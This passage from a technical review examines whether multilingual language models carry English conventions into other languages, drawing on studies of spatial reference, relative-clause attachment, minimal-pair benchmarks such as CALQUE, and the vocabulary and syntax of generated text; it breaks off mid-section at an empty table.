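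The same study describes the reflected convention as the Spanish convention too, so it is not peculiar to English. GPT-4o's answers fit it slightly better in Swedish (33.5) and Turkish (33.6) than in English. The model may be following a convention shared by several well-documented languages, of which English is the largest.

Machine translation adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked the questions by translating them back into English, and dropped 23 of 132 candidate languages because the translation failed or GPT-4o did not answer yes or no. But this check cannot reveal a difference in convention. For example, the Hausa word for "front" is translated back as "front" whichever side speakers mean by it.

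GPT-4o may also be unable to change conventions at all. When the researchers asked in English for a description from the woman's or the car's perspective, every model scored close to chance. The researchers suggest that online captions usually describe a picture from the viewer's perspective, so models are trained on few examples of other viewpoints. For Tamil and Hausa, they also blame training on captions translated from English. This is plausible, since *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) reports that most multilingual vision-language models and benchmarks derive from English ones. But COMFORT did not test the effect of captions, and GPT-4o's training data are not public.

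GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the Tamil and Hausa comparison on a newer model. The nearest later work is *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen models on written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages, not including Tamil or Hausa. Its questions measure whether models answer correctly, not which convention they follow. On questions about viewpoint, GPT-4o scored 32% in English and 36% in both Korean and Arabic. Native speakers in a pilot got none of these questions right in any language, so their answers cannot serve as a baseline. *FoREST* (2025), another recent test of frames of reference, covers only English.

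### Who was on the balcony?

In "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", the relative clause "who was on the balcony" can describe either person. If the servant was on the balcony, the clause attaches high, to the noun that sits higher in the sentence's grammatical tree. If the actress was there, it attaches low. The lower noun is nearer to the clause in English, and also in Turkish, Japanese and Korean, where the clause comes before both nouns (roughly "on-the-balcony-standing actress's servant"). A model that simply picked the nearest noun would therefore attach low in all four languages.

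English speakers usually attach a relative clause low, while Spanish speakers are often said to attach it high. In *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, Davis and van Schijndel (2020) note that a preference for low attachment is much rarer across languages than one for high attachment. These tendencies depend on the sentence. For example, people attach high more often when the clause is long or when the high reading makes more sense.

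### Five models in six languages

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave five models 128 sentences in each of six languages. The English, Spanish, French and German sentences came from a 2015 experiment with people by Barbara Hemforth and colleagues, and include "The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who drank". For Japanese and Korean, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the English sentences, and native speakers or professional translators checked the translations. The models had to identify the relative clause and then the person it describes. The table shows how often the models attached high, next to the human preferences used for comparison.

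| | English | Spanish | French | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1% | 48% | 54% | 65% | 55% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 88% | 81% | 93% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 22% | 27% | 27% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 39% | 44% | 46% | 60% | 0% |

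The models' readings vary by language. All five attached high more often in Spanish, French, German and Japanese than in English. In French and German, GPT-4o and Llama 3 still attached low more often than not, which is closer to the English pattern, while Gemini attached high in 81% of French answers and 93% of German ones.

All five models attached low in Korean, although Korean speakers attach high. This looks like the best evidence of a pull toward English, except that Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 attached high even less often in Korean than in English. Copying the English convention would not produce a rate below the English one, so these models could instead be choosing the nearest noun.

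The Japanese and Korean figures also rest on less than half of the answers, because the researchers excluded those in which the model misidentified the relative clause. This removed 58% of the Japanese answers and 54% of the Korean ones, compared with less than 5% in each European language. On average, about 54 Japanese answers and 59 Korean ones remained per model. Four models match the human preference in Japanese, but Claude and Gemini barely do, at 55% and 52%.

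The researchers suspect that models translate Japanese and Korean into English internally, partly because some answers were in English. Llama 3 answered the Korean questions almost entirely in English. But English also appeared in answers to the Japanese questions, where most models did not attach low. The researchers acknowledge the difference between the two languages and suggest that models may handle Korean worse because they have less training text in it.

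The models' choices also depended on where the two nouns appeared in the sentence. In Spanish, French and German, they attached the relative clause high significantly more often when the two-noun phrase was the object ("The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who drank") than when it was the subject. People showed a similar pattern, especially in German and Spanish. In English, the effect on the models was small and not statistically significant. A model that applied English preferences to the other languages would have no obvious reason to show a stronger effect in them.

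### Do Spanish speakers attach high or low?

The interpretation of a good part of the table depends on which attachment Spanish speakers prefer. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues treat them as attaching low, which makes Gemini and GPT-3.5 look wrong and GPT-4o look right. But their review of earlier work lists Spanish among the high-attaching languages. Much of the psycholinguistic literature also finds that Spanish speakers attach high, from a 1988 study by Fernando Cuetos and Don Mitchell to a 2003 study by Eva Fernández that used matching English and Spanish sentences.

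The disagreement may come from the test sentences. In the 2015 experiment, Spanish speakers' preference varied with the clause's length and position, so the average over those items could favour low attachment even if Spanish speakers attach high elsewhere. The 2015 answers are the better baseline for this test because the models read the same items, but they are a poor basis for concluding that Spanish speakers generally attach low.

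If the general preference is high, Gemini's 88% matches it and GPT-4o's 22% departs from it toward English. If the preference on these items is low, GPT-4o matches it and Gemini departs from it in the direction away from English. In either case, the models do not all collapse to the English convention.

### The effect of sentences and answer order

*Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) reports a second test by the same researchers, with new sentences. They gave three models 96 ambiguous sentences in each of six languages, such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", and asked them to choose between two numbered answers to a question such as who had the beard. This time the researchers counted Spanish as a high-attaching language. The table shows the share of high attachment, averaged over three orders of the answers.

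| | English | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 7% | 25% | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 12% | 40% | 48% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 26% | 56% | 58% | 41% | 41% |

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues conclude that models default to low attachment in every language, except for Llama in Russian. Most of the high-attachment rates are indeed below 50%. But every model attached high more often in Spanish, Russian and Japanese than in English or Chinese, so the differences between languages mostly match those among human readers, with the models' rates shifted toward low attachment overall. The size of this shift is unclear because only English speakers were tested on these sentences. The 65 participants attached high 27% of the time, more often than any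 of the models did in English. A general lean toward low attachment, combined with some knowledge of each language, would explain these results better than copying the English convention would.

The two tests gave different results for the same model. GPT-4o chose high attachment in 70% of its Japanese answers in the first test and 33% in the second, while its Korean share was 4% in the first and 28% in the second. The different sentences and question formats could both be responsible.

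The order of the answer options also mattered, although the researchers describe the models as generally consistent. Llama chose high attachment in 23% of its Korean answers with one order and 55% with the reverse. In all six languages, Claude chose a reading more often when it was listed second. In Japanese, this moved its share of high attachment from 9% to 38%. A test with only one order could easily have reported a difference between languages that came from the order of the options.

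The Turkish result points in the opposite direction from English. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) asked 86 native speakers about 40 sentences with two possible readings, one more plausible than the other. In "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong", for instance, the model is more likely to have run away. People chose high attachment 45.7% of the time overall, from 26% when low attachment was more plausible to 65% when high attachment was. Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3-30B chose high attachment for 16 of the 20 sentences it received, while a small Turkish model did so for 12 of 40.

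Qwen3 attached high slightly more often when the low reading was the plausible one (9 of 10 sentences, compared with 7 of 10). If English were influencing the multilingual model, it should have been the one to attach low. Karakaş measured Qwen3's preference by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, so the model may have been responding to their wording instead of the ambiguity.

### Networks that never saw English

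A model trained on Spanish alone can show whether low attachment in Spanish needs English at all. Davis and van Schijndel ran this experiment in 2020 with recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. They trained five networks on English Wikipedia and five on Spanish Wikipedia, then used the number of the verb to force a reading. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", "was" can only go with the nephew, so the clause attaches high. In "the nephews of the teacher that was divorced", it attaches low. The researchers measured how unexpected "was" is in each version by its surprisal,

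$$\text{surprisal}(w_i)=-\log p(w_i\mid w_1\ldots w_{i-1})$$

and subtracted the value for low attachment from the value for high attachment. A positive difference means that the network expects low attachment.

The English networks preferred low attachment, with a difference of 0.77. The Spanish networks showed no preference on Fernández's original sentences and a weaker preference for low attachment, 0.21, on a much larger set. The Spanish speakers in her study preferred high attachment, and English text could not have caused the networks to differ from them.

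The networks could learn to prefer high attachment. In an artificial language, they did so once half of the relative clauses in training attached high, and they preferred low attachment when 40% or fewer did. Real Spanish text contains too few high attachments for them to learn this preference. Among clauses with only one possible reading, low attachment was 69% more frequent than high attachment in Spanish Wikipedia and 21% more frequent in a collection of Spanish news. Davis and van Schijndel suggest that different pressures guide writing and reading, so Spanish speakers can prefer high attachment when they read an ambiguous sentence even though the text they write, which language models learn from, contains mostly low attachment.

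A tendency to choose the nearest noun also played a part, at least in English. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", "that was boring" can only describe the boy, but the English networks still favoured a verb that agreed with "the girls".

Today's models differ greatly from these networks, and Gemini's 88% in Spanish shows that a model can learn to attach high. But the experiment provides an explanation for low attachment that does not involve English, so the attachment results are weaker evidence for an English-centric default than the COMFORT results. COMFORT's Tamil result also has an explanation that does not involve English, because a model that calls the left side of every picture "left" will appear to follow the English convention even if it learned nothing from English. This does not explain the Hausa result, where the English and local conventions differ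 on front and behind. A model trained only on captions by Hausa speakers would provide the missing comparison, but no such model seems to exist yet.

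## Sentence probabilities: do models prefer English patterns in other languages?

Researchers can compare multilingual models with models trained only on Spanish or only on Greek text by the probabilities each assigns to sentences. This method needs no question or answer options, so it avoids the "all of the above" answers and order effects that complicated the earlier tests.

### Comparing two sentences with the same meaning

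A language model gives a probability to each next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. On its own, this number says little about how good the sentence is. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

where m is a message that someone might want to convey and g records whether they convey it grammatically. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, finds the grammatical "The moons emerge" less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

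Researchers compare two sentences with the same message, known as a minimal pair. Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced the approach in 2016 to test verb agreement in English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 101 languages, with more than 128,000 pairs such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks".

One sentence in each of those pairs is ungrammatical, whereas both may be grammatical in a study of conventions. The comparison then shows which wording the model gives a higher probability, not whether it has learned a rule.

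### Multilingual BERT in Spanish and Greek

*Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022), an early test of English influence, compared multilingual BERT with BETO, a similar model trained on Spanish, and GreekBERT, trained on Greek. Multilingual BERT is a small Google model that predicts missing words instead of writing text. Spanish speakers often drop the subject pronoun, as in *Habita en Perú* ("lives in Peru"), while English speakers nearly always need one. Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb, while English speakers almost always put it first.

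Papadimitriou and colleagues compared separate sets of sentences rather than minimal pairs, because rewriting a natural sentence often makes it awkward. They collected 283 Spanish sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without one, and 1,446 Greek sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. For each sentence, they took the model's score for one word that represents the construction, such as the main verb in Spanish. They divided the average score for the English-like sentences by the average for the others. In both languages, this ratio was significantly higher for multilingual BERT than for the model trained only on that language.

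However, two models with identical predictions could have different ratios. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the ratio but not the probabilities. For example, averages of 10 and 8 give a ratio of 1.25, but adding 10 to every logit raises them to 20 and 18, which give 1.11. Part of the reported difference may come from such shifts.

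The comparison also cannot isolate the influence of English, because other languages in multilingual BERT's training data, such as French, require subject pronouns too. Papadimitriou and colleagues add that the Spanish and Greek training text may have covered fewer topics or included translations from English.

English-like word order may also have an advantage that does not come from English. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language. Models trained on 5 megabytes of text predicted subject-verb-object languages no better than others, but models trained on 1 gigabyte predicted them much better. The paper compares different languages rather than two word orders within Greek, but its result is a reason not to attribute every English-like preference to English text.

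### The four sentences in CALQUE

Nakai and colleagues released the CALQUE benchmark, named after the linguistic term for an overly literal translation, in November 2026. It uses true pairs and adds a control language. Each contrast has four sentences, two in English and two in another language. In each language, one sentence follows a native grammatical pattern and the other follows a pattern transferred from another language.

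| Contrast | Language of the sentence | Native pattern | Transferred pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and English | French | *Je joue du violoncelle* | *Je joue le violoncelle* |
| | English | I play the cello | I play of the cello |
| Swedish and English | Swedish | *Jag bäddade sängen* | *Jag gjorde sängen* |
| | English | I made the bed | I bedded the bed |
| German and English | German | *Das Wasser fühlt sich kalt an* | *Das Wasser fühlt kalt* |
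| | English | The water feels cold | The water feels itself cold |

The benchmark also covers Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. Its 669 meanings concern body parts, everyday activities and sensory experience. The annotators wrote the sentences for the first 58 meanings from scratch. For most of the rest, GPT-5.1 drafted the sentences, the researchers corrected them, and native speakers then checked them. Of the 5,583 pairs in which native speakers preferred the native pattern, 1,660 are in English and 2,671 compare a native pattern in another language with an English one. The remaining 1,252 are Japanese pairs that test patterns from the other five languages.

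Nakai and colleagues tested 39 models, all with downloadable weights. The method needs the probability of every word in a given sentence, which companies usually do not provide for closed models, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial systems.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

The two sentences in a pair can differ in length and in how common their words are. To allow for this, the researchers use a score called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio):

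$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log p(S)-\log p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

Here p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, p_uni(S) is the probability its tokens would have if each appeared independently at its usual frequency, and |S| is the number of tokens. SLOR measures how much, on average, context helps the model predict each token.

Suppose a model gives the two French sentences these values, which are invented.

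| | log p | log p_uni | Tokens | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Je joue du violoncelle* | −20 | −32 | 4 | 3.00 |
| *Je joue le violoncelle* | −19 | −30 | 4 | 2.75 |

The English-patterned sentence is about 2.7 times as probable, but only because *le* is a more common word than *du*. After the correction, the native sentence scores higher by 3.00 − 2.75 = 0.25. The model fails the pair when this difference, called ΔSLOR, is negative.

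Dividing by length still does not make a short and a long sentence fully comparable. A Japanese speaker would say 背中を掻いた, literally "scratched back", while the English-patterned version, 私は私の背中を掻いた, spells out "I" and "my". If the context makes the extra words easy to predict, they can raise the per-token average even when the longer sentence is less probable as a whole. All 28 models that Nakai and colleagues classify as English-centric failed this pair. They found similar results when they repeated their analysis without the correction for word frequency, but the uncorrected measure is also an average per token.

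Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give an idea of how much length can matter. They reused sentence pairs from a Swedish book on translated-sounding language, in which length favoured the translated-sounding version. Llama 3 8B preferred the natural version in 39% of all pairs, but in 57% of the pairs that were equal in length and whose natural version annotators agreed was clearly better. For a version of Llama with extra training on Scandinavian text, the share rose from 49% to 81%. Restricting the pairs this way removed unclear pairs as well as those of unequal length, so length explains only part of the change.

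### Failure rates by language

The table shows how often four multilingual models failed. Only Aya Expanse had been instruction-tuned. The last row, calculated from the published pair counts, shows how often the native speakers' preference was strong rather than weak.

| | English | German | Swedish | French | Portuguese | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.1% | 37.8% | 43.0% | 18.7% | 57.4% | 45.9% | 36.5% |
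| Apertus 70B | 7.5% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 16.1% | 61.0% | 49.9% | 45.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 6.4% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.9% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 22.4% | 59.6% | 48.2% | 36.2% |
| Pairs with a strong human preference | 85.8% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 74.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% | 54.1% |

A model that chose at random would fail half the pairs. In Portuguese, all four models failed more than half, so they favoured the English pattern overall. In Japanese, they failed about half, which could mean either that they have no preference or that their preferences for different patterns cancel out. In French, they mostly chose the native pattern.

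Some failures clearly seem to follow English usage. Chinese speakers say that they "pull" a cello (拉), but 26 of the 28 English-centric models preferred a sentence with 玩, the verb for playing games. The two sentences differ only in the verb, so length does not explain this preference. Other pairs are less well matched. In a Japanese pair about playing chess, which all 28 models failed, the native sentence ends in a plain verb form and the English-patterned one in a polite form.

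Models may be best at English and so reject foreign patterns more reliably in it, which means the large gap between English and the other languages does not by itself show a pull toward English. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in the small bilingual models trained for the study. A language was less influenced by the other language's grammar when it was the model's dominant language.

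The English pairs are also easier. Native speakers had a strong preference in 86% of them (last row). French has the next highest share, and models also failed least often there. This does not explain the whole gap, because models still separated the patterns better in English when Nakai and colleagues used only pairs with strong preferences.

The way the researchers found their contrasts probably widened the gap too. They started with texts by language learners whose first language was English, and grouped the corrections by type. For each language, they then examined the five sufficiently common types on which a small model, Tiny Aya Global, did worst. Although they used the model only to decide what to examine and chose the final constructions by hand, the search favoured English patterns that are hard for models to reject in other languages. They did no matching search for foreign patterns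 that are hard for models to reject in English.

Instruction tuning can also distort the scores. The tuned version of Gemma 4 12B failed 52.8% of the English pairs, compared with 6.2% before tuning. The model is unlikely to write "I play of the cello" that often. Its failure rate probably rose because tuning prepared it for conversations, while the test gives it a bare sentence. Most other tuned models changed much less, and across model families instruction tuning was only weakly associated with the results. Jumelet and colleagues also found that scores on verb agreement can fall after post-training.

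### Models built for other languages

If training text shapes these preferences, a model trained on more Japanese text should do better in Japanese. Nakai and colleagues tested 11 models with a stronger focus on a language other than English. Some were English-centric models that were then trained further on that language, while others were trained with an emphasis on it from the start.

| Model and focus language | Failure rate in focus language | Range for the four models above |
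|---|---|---|
| Swallow 13B, Japanese | 37.8% | 45.9–51.1% |
| LLM-jp 3 172B, Japanese | 41.0% | 45.9–51.1% |
| Manacá 1B, Portuguese | 52.0% | 57.4–61.0% |
| Sabiá 7B, Portuguese | 58.5% | 57.4–61.0% |
| Chinese Llama 2 13B, Chinese | 41.2% | 36.2–45.0% |
| Kolibri 1 70B, German | 39.2% | 34.0–45.9% |
| Lucie 7B, French | 28.3% | 16.1–22.4% |

The focused models did better than the large multilingual models in Japanese, and Manacá did better in Portuguese despite its small size. The focused models had no clear advantage in Chinese or German, and Lucie did worse in French. However, many focused models are older or smaller than the multilingual ones, so it is fairer to compare each one's results in its focus language with its results in other languages. The focused models preferred native patterns significantly more in their focus language than in other non-English languages.

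Two models built on Meta's Llama 2 13B show the effect most clearly. Swallow, which was trained further with an emphasis on Japanese, failed 37.8% of the Japanese pairs and 54.4% of the Chinese ones. Chinese Llama 2, whose further training emphasised Chinese, failed 63.6% of the Japanese pairs and 41.2% of the Chinese ones. These preferences therefore depend on the training mix, not only on how hard the pairs are.

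Still, Swallow failed only 6.2% of the English pairs, compared with 37.8% of the Japanese pairs. Its early training on English could explain the difference, but so could the selection of the pairs and the weaker human preferences in Japanese.

### Japanese sentences with English, German or Chinese patterns

The Japanese control addresses the question of direction. For a given meaning, let N be the native Japanese sentence, E a Japanese sentence with the English pattern, and O one with the German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese pattern. The researchers calculate how much more strongly a model prefers N over O than N over E:

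$$[\mathrm{SLOR}(N)-\mathrm{SLOR}(O)]-[\mathrm{SLOR}(N)-\mathrm{SLOR}(E)]=\mathrm{SLOR}(E)-\mathrm{SLOR}(O)$$

The native sentence cancels out, so the test compares two kinds of unnatural Japanese. Poor ability in Japanese alone should not make a model favour E over O, but a pull toward English would. The non-English failure rates alone cannot provide this comparison, because all the pairs behind them take the foreign pattern from English.

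On average across the five other source languages, the models scored the English-patterned sentences higher (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). The researchers used only meanings for which the annotator strongly preferred the native sentence to both foreign-patterned ones. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not measure the size of the difference.

A model might also score E higher because the English-patterned sentence is less strange than O. "Strongly preferred" was the top category on the scale, so it could cover both a slightly stiff sentence and an absurd one. If the German or Chinese patterns tend to sound worse in Japanese, a model with no bias toward English would also score E higher. Asking native speakers to compare E and O directly would help settle this.

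The choice of constructions also biases the benchmark toward English patterns. The researchers used errors by English-speaking learners and failures of Tiny Aya Global to help choose constructions, but did not run the same search for patterns from German or French. Drawing on learners of all six languages and later grouping the constructions into broad types probably reduced this bias. A stricter control would choose constructions without looking at any model's errors, or would collect errors from learners with each first language.

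One native Japanese speaker, who had at least upper-intermediate skills in all the source languages except Swedish, annotated the control pairs. A second annotator checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the first on whether the preference for the native sentence was strong in 86% of them. But the agreement figures imply that the second annotator did not prefer the native sentence at all in 15 of the 50. The main comparison uses only pairs that the first annotator marked as strong, and at most seven of the 15 can be such pairs. The main annotations for the other languages also came mostly from one person each, and second annotators checked 50 pairs per language.

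The amount of evidence varies by source language. In the control, the native sentence was strongly preferred to the French-patterned one in 272 pairs, but to the Portuguese-patterned one in only 37. Only Japanese has such a control, so the result may not hold for German or Swedish, which are much closer to English.

Even if the pull is real, it may come from translated Japanese text instead of English text. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

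Despite these weaknesses, the control is better evidence of which language the influence comes from than the questionnaire on "this" and "that" or the tests of relative clauses. It compares English with five other possible sources, while in those studies the source mostly had to be inferred from the answers.

### Larger models and shared preferences

Model size had little association with the preference for native patterns. EuroLLM's failure rate fell from 65.5% to 59.6% in Portuguese and from 54.5% to 51.1% in Japanese between the 1.7 and 22 billion parameter models, but barely changed in German and Chinese. By contrast, Jumelet and colleagues found that model size strongly affected accuracy on verb agreement. A larger model may learn a rule more reliably without getting better at choosing between two acceptable wordings, especially if its training text contains both.

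How strongly people preferred the native sentence was a better predictor. In separate regressions for four model families, the standardised coefficient for human preference ranged from 0.12 to 0.31, modest but statistically significant in every family. The models have therefore learned something about native preferences, even in the languages where they often fail.

The same pairs also tended to be easy or hard across the English-centric models. Nakai and colleagues ranked the pairs by each model's ΔSLOR. The rankings correlated at about 0.76 to 0.84 among English-centric models, even between models from different developers, compared with about 0.36 to 0.64 between English-centric and other models.

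Nakai and colleagues suggest that shared aspects of training may matter more than model scale. The lower correlations with the other models fit this suggestion, but a common English influence is only one possible explanation. Sentence length or the strength of the human preference may also affect the English-centric models in similar ways. The English-centric group is also broad enough to include Apertus, which has a large share of non-English pretraining data.

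### Swedish film dialogue with and without the English source

Kunz and colleagues tested Swedish with less controlled but more natural sentences. They took 600 English subtitle lines from film and television whose machine translations sounded translated, and a native speaker wrote more idiomatic versions in Swedish. For "Poor little thing", the machine produced *Stackars lilla sak*, in which *sak* means an object. A Swede would say *Din stackare*, roughly "you poor one".

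The 16 models, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer, preferred the idiomatic version in 46% to 58% of pairs, which is close to chance, as in the Swedish part of CALQUE. But here scores did rise with size within the Gemma 3 family, from 47% for the smallest untuned model to 55% for the largest. The extra Scandinavian training raised Llama 3 8B from 48% to 57%.

When the researchers added the English line and an instruction to translate it, the models preferred the idiomatic version in only 32–49% of pairs. Three of the best models preferred 37–45% of obviously literal translations without the English line and 54–71% with it, even with ten preceding lines as context. This shows that English in the prompt can make a model favour English wording, although the instruction to translate may itself encourage literal translation.

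The test has no control language, and every unidiomatic sentence came from a machine translation system. Models might favour such sentences for their common, predictable words. When Kunz and colleagues replaced these translations with ones by GPT-5, models chose the human version less often, but many of the GPT-5 translations were good. The annotators rated about 40% of them as acceptable as the human version and another 6% as better.

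### Puzzles in unfamiliar languages

Similarity to English may also affect how well models work out a new language. In Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, contestants infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences, then translate new ones. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 629 such puzzles in 41 languages that have little text online. They recorded which grammatical features each puzzle involved and whether English shares them.

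Models did better on puzzles with more English-like features. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.49 for eight models and close to zero for the two weakest. For example, two puzzles had the same setup and tested the order of nouns and adjectives. Most models fully solved the one in Mapudungan, which has the same order as English, but none solved more than 30% of the one in Mixtepec Zapotec, which has the opposite order.

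These scores measure accuracy, not which convention a model follows, and all the puzzles involve translation into or out of English. Complex word structure was also a stronger obstacle for every model, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.64. English has relatively simple word structure, which may partly explain why English-like puzzles are easier. Marking the boundaries between the parts of words improved the better models' scores on a set of nine puzzles. Choudhary and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 60% to 65% of the problems, compared with at most 53% for the earlier models, but word structure remained an obstacle, with a correlation of −0.74.

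## The text models write and how readers take it

To see which conventions models follow in practice, researchers collect thousands of generated texts and compare them with native writing. Sentence probabilities only show which of two given wordings is more likely under a model, whereas a user who asks for an essay leaves the wording to the model.

### Vocabulary in English, Chinese and French

Guo and colleagues asked six open models, two each from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, to describe their 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the words in each model's texts and those in the Wikipedia entries, multiplied by 100. The first row compares human texts with other human texts.

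| | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 |

Every model exceeds the human reference by more in Chinese and French than in English. Mistral 7B v0.3 is the most extreme case. Its vocabulary nearly matches human English but is 13 points above the reference in Chinese. The true gaps are probably wider, because the human reference compares texts on different topics, while the models wrote about the same topics as the Wikipedia entries.

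This measure cannot show whether the unusual word choices come from English. English and Chinese share almost no words, so comparing a model's Chinese vocabulary with native English vocabulary would be pointless. Some of the gap between the models' Chinese vocabulary and that of human writers may come from repetitiveness. When Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes word choices more random, every model's Chinese vocabulary moved closer to the human vocabulary.

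### Sentence structure

Sentence structure is easier to compare across languages, because a parser can describe all of them with the same word classes and grammatical relations. Guo and colleagues first used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. In "he was named", both "he" and "was" depend on "named".

Next, a program labelled each word with its class, such as pronoun or verb. It then extended each label twice with the labels of the neighbouring words in the tree, so that each round of labels described larger pieces of the sentence. The similarity of two sentences is the number of matching labels across all three rounds. "He was named" and "it was built" match on all three words in every round, which gives a similarity of 9. "He was named" and "she slept" match on the pronoun and the verb in the first round and only on the pronoun in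 the second, which gives 3.

The last step compares the set of human sentences with the set of model sentences, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{K}_{hh}+\overline{K}_{mm}-2\,\overline{K}_{hm}$$

Here the three terms are the average similarity between two human sentences, between two model sentences, and between a human sentence and a model sentence. If the averages were 5, 6 and 4, the result would be 5 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 3. If all three were 5, the result would be 0. The table shows the published values, again in percent.

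| | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 14.8 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

Guo and colleagues warn against comparing these values across languages, because the parser analyses some languages in finer detail than others. In the English column, all six models write sentences that differ clearly from those people write. That difference cannot come from following English conventions in the wrong language, and whatever causes it could also account for some of the models' distance from native Chinese.

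Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1's Chinese sentence structure is closer to human English than to native Chinese. They base this on a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar items near each other. Such maps are good at keeping close neighbours together but distort longer distances, so they are weak evidence of which of two groups is nearer.

The pattern counts, which cover the passive and two other patterns, show a smaller effect. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how far Llama's Chinese shifts from native Chinese toward native English, as a share of the gap between them.

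| Pattern, with an example from Llama's Chinese | Native English | Native Chinese | Llama's Chinese | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective: 真诚和直接, "sincere and direct" | 37 | 4 | 22 | 0.55 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb: 他被任命, "he was appointed" | 175 | 10 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition: 在此次比赛中, "in this competition" | 300 | 3 | 22 | 0.06 |

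All three patterns are more common in Llama's Chinese than in native Chinese, as an English influence would predict. But the adjective pattern is the only one on which Llama's Chinese is closer to English than to native Chinese.

The choice of patterns also favours the English explanation. Guo and colleagues present them as examples that are frequent in English and in Llama's Chinese but rare in native Chinese, so the table would not show departures from native Chinese that do not resemble English. The third pattern is also a doubtful example. English "at the end of" and Chinese 在此次比赛中 receive the same word classes, but 在…中 is an ordinary Chinese frame around a noun, with no close English equivalent.

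A weakness in the baseline could instead hide part of any English influence. Some Chinese Wikipedia entries may be translations from English, despite the effort to use native text, which would make the "native" counts more English than they should be.

The models' Chinese was also less natural when Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions in English instead of Chinese. For French, the effect of English instructions varied by model.

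All six models date from 2024. The newer versions of Llama and Qwen were closer to human writing than the older ones in every language, but Mistral Nemo improved on its predecessor only in Chinese.

### Traces of translation in German and Spanish

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) examines whether text that models write directly in another language looks like a translation. The researchers trained a classifier for each language to tell native text from human translations. For German, Spanish and Greek, they used European Parliament speeches in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The classifiers ignored topic and relied on surface features such as sentence length, punctuation, sequences of word classes and the frequency of small words like "also". They separated native from translated speeches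 with more than 99% accuracy.

The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the first sentence of a speech and asked them to continue in the same style. They also had both models translate speeches written by people. The table shows how often the classifier labelled the outputs as translated.

| | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
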